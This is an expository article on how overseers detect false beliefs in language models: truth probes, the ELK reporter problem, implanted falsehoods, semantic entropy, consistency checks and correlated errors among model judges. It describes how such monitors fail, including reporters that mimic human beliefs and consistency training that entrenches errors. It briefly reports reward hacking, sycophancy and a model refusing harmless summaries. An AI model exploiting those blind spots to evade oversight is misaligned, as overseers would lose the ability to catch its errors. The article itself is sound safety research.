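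*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only the words of a statement. A word-only classifier trained on statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" gets every statement wrong when tested on "*x* is smaller than *y*". The activation probe for the 13-billion model got 7% right, little better than the word-only classifier. The 70-billion model's probe got 55% right, which is close to guessing. To address this problem, Marks and Tegmark trained on statements together with their opposites, so that a feature like association no longer predicts the label.

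Other changes of subject cause similar problems. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on questions about common misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 AUROC on three other question sets. Training on several sets raised the scores of probes for one model, Mistral-7B, by 42 and 33 percentage points on two of the sets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between several kinds of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training the probes on examples of every kind fixed this too.

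An overseer can therefore train a probe to detect any kind of falsehood they have labelled examples of, but they can't tell from those examples whether it also detects kinds they haven't thought to collect.

### When the people supplying the labels can be wrong

Labels can also be wrong when the model understands a situation better than the people labelling it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may represent the tampering internally even though the footage it predicts looks fine.

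Suppose the cameras guard a diamond. Developers could train a second program, called a *reporter*, to read the prediction model's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People watch the footage and label the right answers. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training:

- A *direct translator* answers according to what the prediction model represents.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that answer.

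The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever the people labelling the cases are right, so their training scores are equal. Once a thief has replaced the diamond and fooled the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. Training may well favour the simulator if it is the simpler program. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, held a competition for ways to rule out the simulator. One type of proposal would reward reporters whose answers respond to changes in the prediction model's internal state. According to the Center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could pass that test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

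A truth probe is a very small reporter and has the same ambiguity. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from related features such as "commonly believed". A probe that has learned "commonly believed" would score a widespread misconception as true even if the model represented it as false. The direct translator would be better, but it would still repeat the prediction model's mistakes. If that model wrongly represents the diamond as safe, both reporters answer "yes".

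One response is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they write one version answered "Yes", *x*⁺, and one answered "No", *x*⁻. They record the activations for both and subtract the average of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves don't separate the two. They then fit a probe, *p*, that makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

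$$L = \big[\,p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-})\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to everything, which would also make the first term zero. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 the loss is 0.25, while with 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.01. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, and suggested a way to choose without labels.

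Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations still held correct answers to some questions that the misleading prompt caused the model to get wrong.

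Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get a perfect loss whether or not it tracks truth. For any rule *h* that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can set *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then (*h* − *h*)², which is zero, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. They point out that the proof shows only that such probes exist, and a real search may not find them.

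"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed that probes trained without labels to find a model's beliefs can find something else instead. In one experiment, the probes were meant to detect whether a film review was positive, but each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while many of them identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A model's activations may contain the views of many people, and the most prominent of these need not be the model's own.

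### Training a probe on the model's own mistakes

An overseer who knows the correct answers to some questions can train a probe to tell the activations behind a model's right answers from those behind its wrong ones. The probe can use any difference between the two groups, so it doesn't require the model to represent its wrong answers as false. But the activations must contain some evidence that an answer is wrong. If right and wrong answers had exactly the same distribution of activations, no classifier could score above 0.5 AUROC, which is chance level, however many labels it had.

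Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested how well two types of error can be separated from right answers. They gave two small open models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might answer "Chicago" because it has learned a strong link between Obama and that city. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They called an error *associated* if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. The table gives the AUROC for separating each type from right answers.

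| Signal | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Each probe was trained on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of the type in question, so a lack of labels is unlikely to explain the low scores. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and much less whether what it recalls is true. Scores of 0.57 to 0.69 mean the probes provide some evidence of associated errors, but an overseer relying on them would have to discard many right answers to catch most of those errors.

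In Llama, associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of answers about the most-viewed. Another 34% of answers about the most-viewed subjects were unassociated errors, so the associated errors, which probes would have had difficulty with, were about three in ten of the mistakes about those subjects. These models are small, and the tests covered only short factual completions.

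An associated error is also not always a settled false belief. A model that links Obama strongly to Chicago may also have learned that he was born in Honolulu. Orgad and colleagues found such cases, but according to *Not One Belief* (2026), the truthfulness signals they studied generalise poorly between datasets. To test settled beliefs properly, researchers have to know what the model learned.

### Falsehoods that researchers implanted

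In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) put known false beliefs into models. They described a world in which a falsehood was true, such as one where bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of 350°F. A language model turned the description into about 40,000 documents like those found online. The researchers then trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on those documents as if they were ordinary training text.

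A truth probe built from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations averaged 95% accuracy on simple statements about cities and numbers. On subjects where a falsehood had been implanted in the model, the probe mostly scored the falsehood as true and the fact it had replaced as false. The probe was tracking what the model now represented as true, so an overseer using it to check facts would have approved the errors.

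In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models hold such beliefs by implanting 24 falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, some were about earlier events, and the rest ranged from subtle technical errors to blatant ones such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. The models used most of the falsehoods in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates several steps removed from the original claim. Most beliefs also persisted through a four-turn debate with another model and after a warning that the model had just learned something false. Extra reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. The blatant falsehoods held up less well. A model could use the false law of gravity to solve a physics problem and then identify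 it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Ordinary truth probes again scored most implanted falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues then built a more demanding probe using labelled implants. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects on which they had not altered the model. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods in the set.

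Even the successes may not carry over to false beliefs a model picks up by itself, which may be harder to find. The probe partly used a feature related to how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues therefore caution that a probe can distinguish an implanted claim without the model disbelieving it. A falsehood learned from ordinary text would lack those traces. An implanted falsehood also usually contradicts something the model had already learned, whereas a model that has read only the wrong year for a battle has not learned a correct year that would conflict with it.

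Probes do better when a model is only playing a part. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and tested it on false claims that those people would have believed. They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement was at 0 and the average true one at 1. After training on 300 in-character answers, the model took on the identity almost every time, but the scores for the outdated claims rose by only 0.05, and the model defended those claims against a challenge just 14% of the time. With a more thorough method of character training, the scores rose by 0.12 and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The probe's scores and the model's behaviour can thus suggest quite different degrees of belief.

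The two studies differ somewhat on the effect of prompts. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that assigned a role changed the model's representation of truth only a little. Slocum and colleagues found that prompts could make a standard probe score falsehoods as true, although the models often abandoned those claims when challenged. Their prompts were the most persuasive of 20 attempts to convince the model of a falsehood, so the results may differ because persuading a model changes that representation more than assigning it a role does.

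*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a model the same falsehood. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 news events. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. Both methods produced models that asserted the falsehood. According to a probe, most models trained on the story-based answers represented the false version as more true than the real one. Models trained on the instructed answers tended to keep more of the original belief. The more of it they kept, the more often they gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.96 after excluding one outlier). The probe therefore detected a real difference between models that gave the same false answers.

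Different internal signals can also conflict. In a related experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more wrong the training answers were, the worse a truth probe separated similar answers from correct ones. But when the models chose between written options, their probabilities still favoured the correct answer. The models therefore still contained evidence against what they wrote, and an overseer relying on the probe alone would have missed much of it.

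*What happens when you train models on false facts* describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that, after being trained on falsehoods, kept most unrelated beliefs stable but did not always revise related ones. Such a model may assert both a falsehood and claims that conflict with it, and an overseer could find the conflict by asking about both.

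## What does questioning the same system repeatedly reveal?

Questioning a system repeatedly can prove that it has made an error, even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model dates a general's victory to 1706 and his death to 1704, at least one of those dates is wrong. An overseer can see this without a history book, but needs one to find out which date to correct.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this idea into a general test. The overseer picks questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation, and checks whether the model's answers do too:

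$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to question *x*. *P* is a relation between the questions, such as "the second is the negation of the first", and *Q* is the relation the answers must then satisfy, such as "the two probabilities add up to 1". A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the answers are right, because wrong answers can also be consistent with each other.

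### Asking the same question again

The simplest check repeats one question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repetition can expose a guess, as it did with DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai. The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this in three steps:

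1. They sample ten answers to the question.
2. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. They compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls in group *i*, the *semantic entropy* is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose an overseer asks a model ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six answers name KRAS G12C in various wordings, three name KRAS G12D, and one names a different protein. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. The overseer can then check every question that scores above some cut-off. Since these three answers exclude each other, at most six of the ten can be right, so at least four are wrong. (The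 correct answer is G12C, but the calculation would be the same if all ten were wrong.)

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that weights each group by the model's own probabilities, which performed about as well as counting. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on its activations scored 0.69. The grouping step can make mistakes. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method counted these as two different meanings and raised a false alarm.

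To check a longer text, the researchers split it into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions back to the model. Errors in longer texts tend to come in runs, and the later errors in a run are harder to detect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four small open models. Entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and these later claims were nearly four times as common. Once a model has written something false, it continues as if it were true, with less apparent doubt. An overseer who finds one doubtful claim should therefore also check the claims after it, even if the model answers questions about them consistently.

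### Asking related questions

Repeating a question word for word reveals only random variation. When Fluri and colleagues reworded forecasting questions, they found many large disagreements between the answers, and randomness could explain less than a fifth of them. They also tried checks based on logic or the rules of a task, in three areas where the right answer is hard to establish.

Chess programs play far better than people, so nobody can reliably check their assessments of difficult positions. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. If a program rates the two boards differently, at least one rating is wrong. In one study, researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), on 200,000 such positions. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2%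 of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% (about 180 positions). A search designed to find serious failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

A related check compares Leela's rating of a position before and after its own recommended move, which should hardly change the rating. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate. In this case, further analysis of the position showed which estimate was wrong, so the contradiction helped identify a specific blunder.

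Nobody can check a forecast against the outcome until the event happens. The table shows how often two OpenAI models from 2023 broke four rules by a wide margin (more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event happens and doesn't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | The same event gets the same chance in any wording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
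| Monotonicity | A forecast world record for 100 metres never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved greatly on the simple checks but only slightly on Bayes' rule, so harder checks may still find errors as models improve. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a similar pattern when questions to Qwen 3 models were paraphrased. Larger models and those that reasoned before answering were more stable, but they still often changed their answers.

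In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers altered their criminal records. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record and granted it on one that was plainly worse. At least one decision in each of these pairs must be wrong, though lawyers may disagree about which.

An overseer could also use such checks to rank systems, but the ranking may not match their accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared a range of forecasters' violations of ten logical checks with their actual errors. Violations of one check on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction websites. For the negation check, the correlation was −0.36 on questions written from news articles, so there the forecasters that broke the rule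 more tended to forecast slightly better. Part of any positive correlation comes from stronger models being both more consistent and more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, even though its forecasts are useless.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) used repeated questioning to audit the language model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model has roughly 3 billion parameters and is already on many people's devices, where it typically runs with no other system checking its output. The auditors used only the public interface, so they could see the model's answers but not its probabilities or activations.

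The Apple model's stated confidence gave almost no indication of whether its answers were right. On factual questions it averaged 98.8% for right and wrong answers alike, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The auditors also asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model confidently made up an answer to 69% of them, compared with between 7% and 26% for three other small models. It was also too cautious when asked to summarise, refusing 18% of 310 harmless texts, although the summaries it did write were more faithful to their sources than those of the other three.

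To test whether a user could spot the errors, the auditors took 3,019 short answers the model had given with high confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to identify the wrong answers from 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, and a different type of classifier reached 0.57.

They then asked each question five times and measured how much the answers agreed. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. The best signal from a single answer reached 0.56 on trivia, and answer length reached 0.68 on mathematics.

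When the auditors made the system decline to answer whenever the five samples disagreed too much, confident fabrication on a set of 76 false-premise questions fell from 75% to 3%. (The earlier figure of 69% comes from the larger set of 110.) On 103 ordinary factual questions, accuracy among the questions answered rose from 43% to 83%. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
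|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five answers, declining on disagreement | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The filter removed 54 of the 59 errors but also 20 of the 44 right answers, leaving only 28% of the questions answered. Fabrication on false-premise questions fell partly because the system became more reluctant to answer in general. It declined 97% of those questions, which is the right response to them, but it also declined 72% of the ordinary questions. A looser cut-off would keep more right answers and let through more errors. Each question also takes five times the computation, which drains the battery and slows answers on a phone.

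Pandey and colleagues audited one company's model, did not record its version, and tested the filter at a single setting on about a hundred questions of each kind. Model size probably matters most. A model with 3 billion parameters lacks many facts, so a large share of its errors are likely to be guesses, which this filter can catch. Larger models make fewer such errors.

### Errors that stay the same

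A model with a stable false belief will give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if 15 further samples all match its meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

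For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.92 on trivia questions. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.52 on trivia questions and 0.46, which is below chance, on science questions. This follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. They all have an entropy of zero or close to it, while some right answers vary a little, so the errors look at least as certain as the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues had said that semantic entropy was not meant for errors learned from training data.

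More recent models have the same problem. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants for each type of change. They scored how far the answers agreed, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

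Less consistent answers were still more likely to be wrong. Answers with a score below 0.8 were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 6% for those with higher scores. But most answers had high scores, and so did most of the errors. An overseer who accepted only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Raising the cut-off hardly helps, because most of the remaining errors are at or near complete agreement. These figures count each question up to ten times, once for each type of change, so an answer that was consistent under reordering may have been inconsistent under translation. An overseer who combined all ten types might therefore catch more than the 40% of errors that the average suggests.

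The share of stable errors can be much higher when the questions are hard for the model. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), models that carry out tasks in several steps succeeded overall on 82% to 87% of tasks when they repeated nearly the same steps on each attempt, and on 41% to 65% when the steps varied widely. On hard tasks the pattern reversed. Automatic scoring marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases as wrong, though roughly 30% of those seem to have been scoring faults. A consistency cut-off that works on easy questions can therefore badly mislead an overseer on hard ones, where it is most needed.

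### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer seven times in ten and the right one three times. Its semantic entropy is 0.61, which may be high enough to prompt a check. If training then rewards the model for giving its most common answer, it may end up giving the wrong answer every time. Its entropy would then be zero, and repeating the question would no longer give the overseer a reason to check the answer.

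Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe how training can reinforce a model's wrong answer. In the method they studied, the model answers a question many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. When that answer is wrong, training makes it even more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the most common answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

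Yet the method often works. In Liao and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-4B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 50% to 88%. Giving extra votes to solutions that passed a check by computer code raised the score to 89.5%, and helped more on harder problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) suggests why. Each training step combines adjustments from many questions, and a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the majority is wrong for unrelated reasons on different questions, the resulting adjustments largely cancel, while those from correct majorities add up.

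The researchers tested this by changing the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels preserved the direction of training, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length did not. They therefore expect the method to fail when errors have something in common, as with widespread misconceptions. Such misconceptions are also among the hardest errors to find by repeated questioning.

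Other faults follow a similar pattern. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to score well, but it tended to increase sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear only under some conditions and strengthens those that are stable. However, much of the improvement was explained by retraining the models on their own outputs.

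Training can have this effect even when developers don't intend to hide errors. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the version trained further to be a helpful assistant. Ten sampled answers all had the same meaning on 1% of questions for the base version and 28.5% for the assistant. On such questions, methods that depend on differences between samples have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because there are no differences to measure. The effect varied greatly between models and was almost absent in some, so an overseer should measure it before relying on repeated sampling.

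Wrong answers are usually more useful to an overseer when they are inconsistent, because the inconsistency gives a reason to check. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) acknowledges that consistency training can produce consistent but wrong answers, but argues that these are better than inconsistent wrong ones because they are more predictable.

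As a precaution, developers can keep some checks out of training. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but did not reliably improve on others or become more accurate. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Checks that a model has not been trained or prompted to pass can still expose contradictions, if the false belief conflicts with something else the model will assert.

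## When is agreement between models evidence of truth?

Agreement between models is evidence of truth only to the extent that the models would be unlikely to make the same mistake. A second model can catch a stable false belief that repeated questioning of the first misses, as long as the second doesn't share that belief. For example, when three models gave the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, comparing their answers exposed errors because the titles differed. If all three had given the same wrong title, the error would have looked like a well-confirmed fact.

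### The false-agreement rate

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call it *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim. For each claim in a set of false claims, *E*₁ is 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it. *E*₂ is defined the same way for the second model. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ over the set are the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA.

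The covariance of the two errors is FA − *p*₁*p*₂. It also equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂. A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Putting the two expressions together gives

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from *correlated errors*, which two models make on the same items more often than chance predicts.

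Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of the time. The standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.218, so a correlation of 0.25 adds 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 1.6 percentage points, for a total of about 2.1%. The total can't exceed 5%, because the second model accepts only 5% of false claims.

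| | Correlation | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that the other model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Moderately correlated errors | 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The false-agreement rate therefore varies tenfold even though each model's accuracy stays the same. When the models' errors overlap as much as possible, the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the more accurate one accepts, so requiring both models to agree filters out none of those claims.

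Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence of truth when more of the claims are false to begin with. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and both models accept all 800 true ones. They will both accept one false claim if their errors are independent and ten if their errors overlap as much as possible, so between 0.1% and 1.2% of the claims they both accept are false. If 800 of the 1,000 claims are false, that share rises to between 2% and 17% at the same error rates.

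Lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of choosing a second model that differs from the first. Replacing the model that accepts 5% of false claims with one that accepts 15% raises false agreement from 2.1% to 2.6%, even though the new model's correlation with the first is only 0.1.

### How similar are different models' errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

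When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. Some of the matches are hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

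Raw agreement can make good models look more alike than they are, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

The score compares c_obs, how much two models agree based on the probabilities they give to each option, with c_exp, how much independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Independent models score 0. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher agreement scores, so their mistakes overlapped more.

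Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer seem to share an error, and this will happen more often with better models. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole trend, because Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of about 0.28 even on short curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes. They suggest that errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. Shared training text would have a similar effect, since models from different companies can learn the same falsehood from it.

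Judges that are built differently can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. Both kinds graded work such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. On the errors that a decision model called Jev made with most confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

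The researchers also tried passing a decision model's least certain verdicts to a language model. This improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off. But many of the verdicts were ratings on a scale, and most judges rated work lower than people did. Shared strictness could explain some of these matching errors without any shared false belief.

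Other studies have found that combining models works well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters, although 31 questions may be too few to detect a real difference. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that choosing the answer reached by a majority of separately trained models can beat using reward models trained to grade each step of a solution. According to its analysis, the decisive condition is that the models' errors are only weakly correlated, which is consistent with the less favourable results.

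### Models that judge in their own favour

A language model that grades answers without an answer key tends to accept errors it would have made. Kim and colleagues used the answers of the most accurate model from each company as the answer key for grading the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

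Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to thousands of questions as right or wrong. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge rated the less accurate model higher.

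Earlier studies, including one by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), found that models acting as judges favour their own outputs. Goel and colleagues found that this bias extended beyond a judge's own family to any model that made similar mistakes. Among equally accurate models, judges gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. An overseer who only stops models from grading their own work will therefore remove just part of the bias.

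### How many votes is a panel worth?

Developers often use a panel of models as judges and take a majority vote, expecting their errors to cancel out. How far they cancel depends on the correlation between them. If *k* judges have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. For *n* independent judges it is σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of judges:

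$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were worth 1.96. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

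All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%). If nine judges who are each right about 68% of the time erred independently, a unanimous answer would be right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still useful evidence, since the majority vote was right on only 72% of all pairs. But an overseer who accepted every unanimous answer would be wrong about one time in eleven.

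The panel was barely more accurate than its best member, which was right on 71.8% of the questions. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Smarter ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

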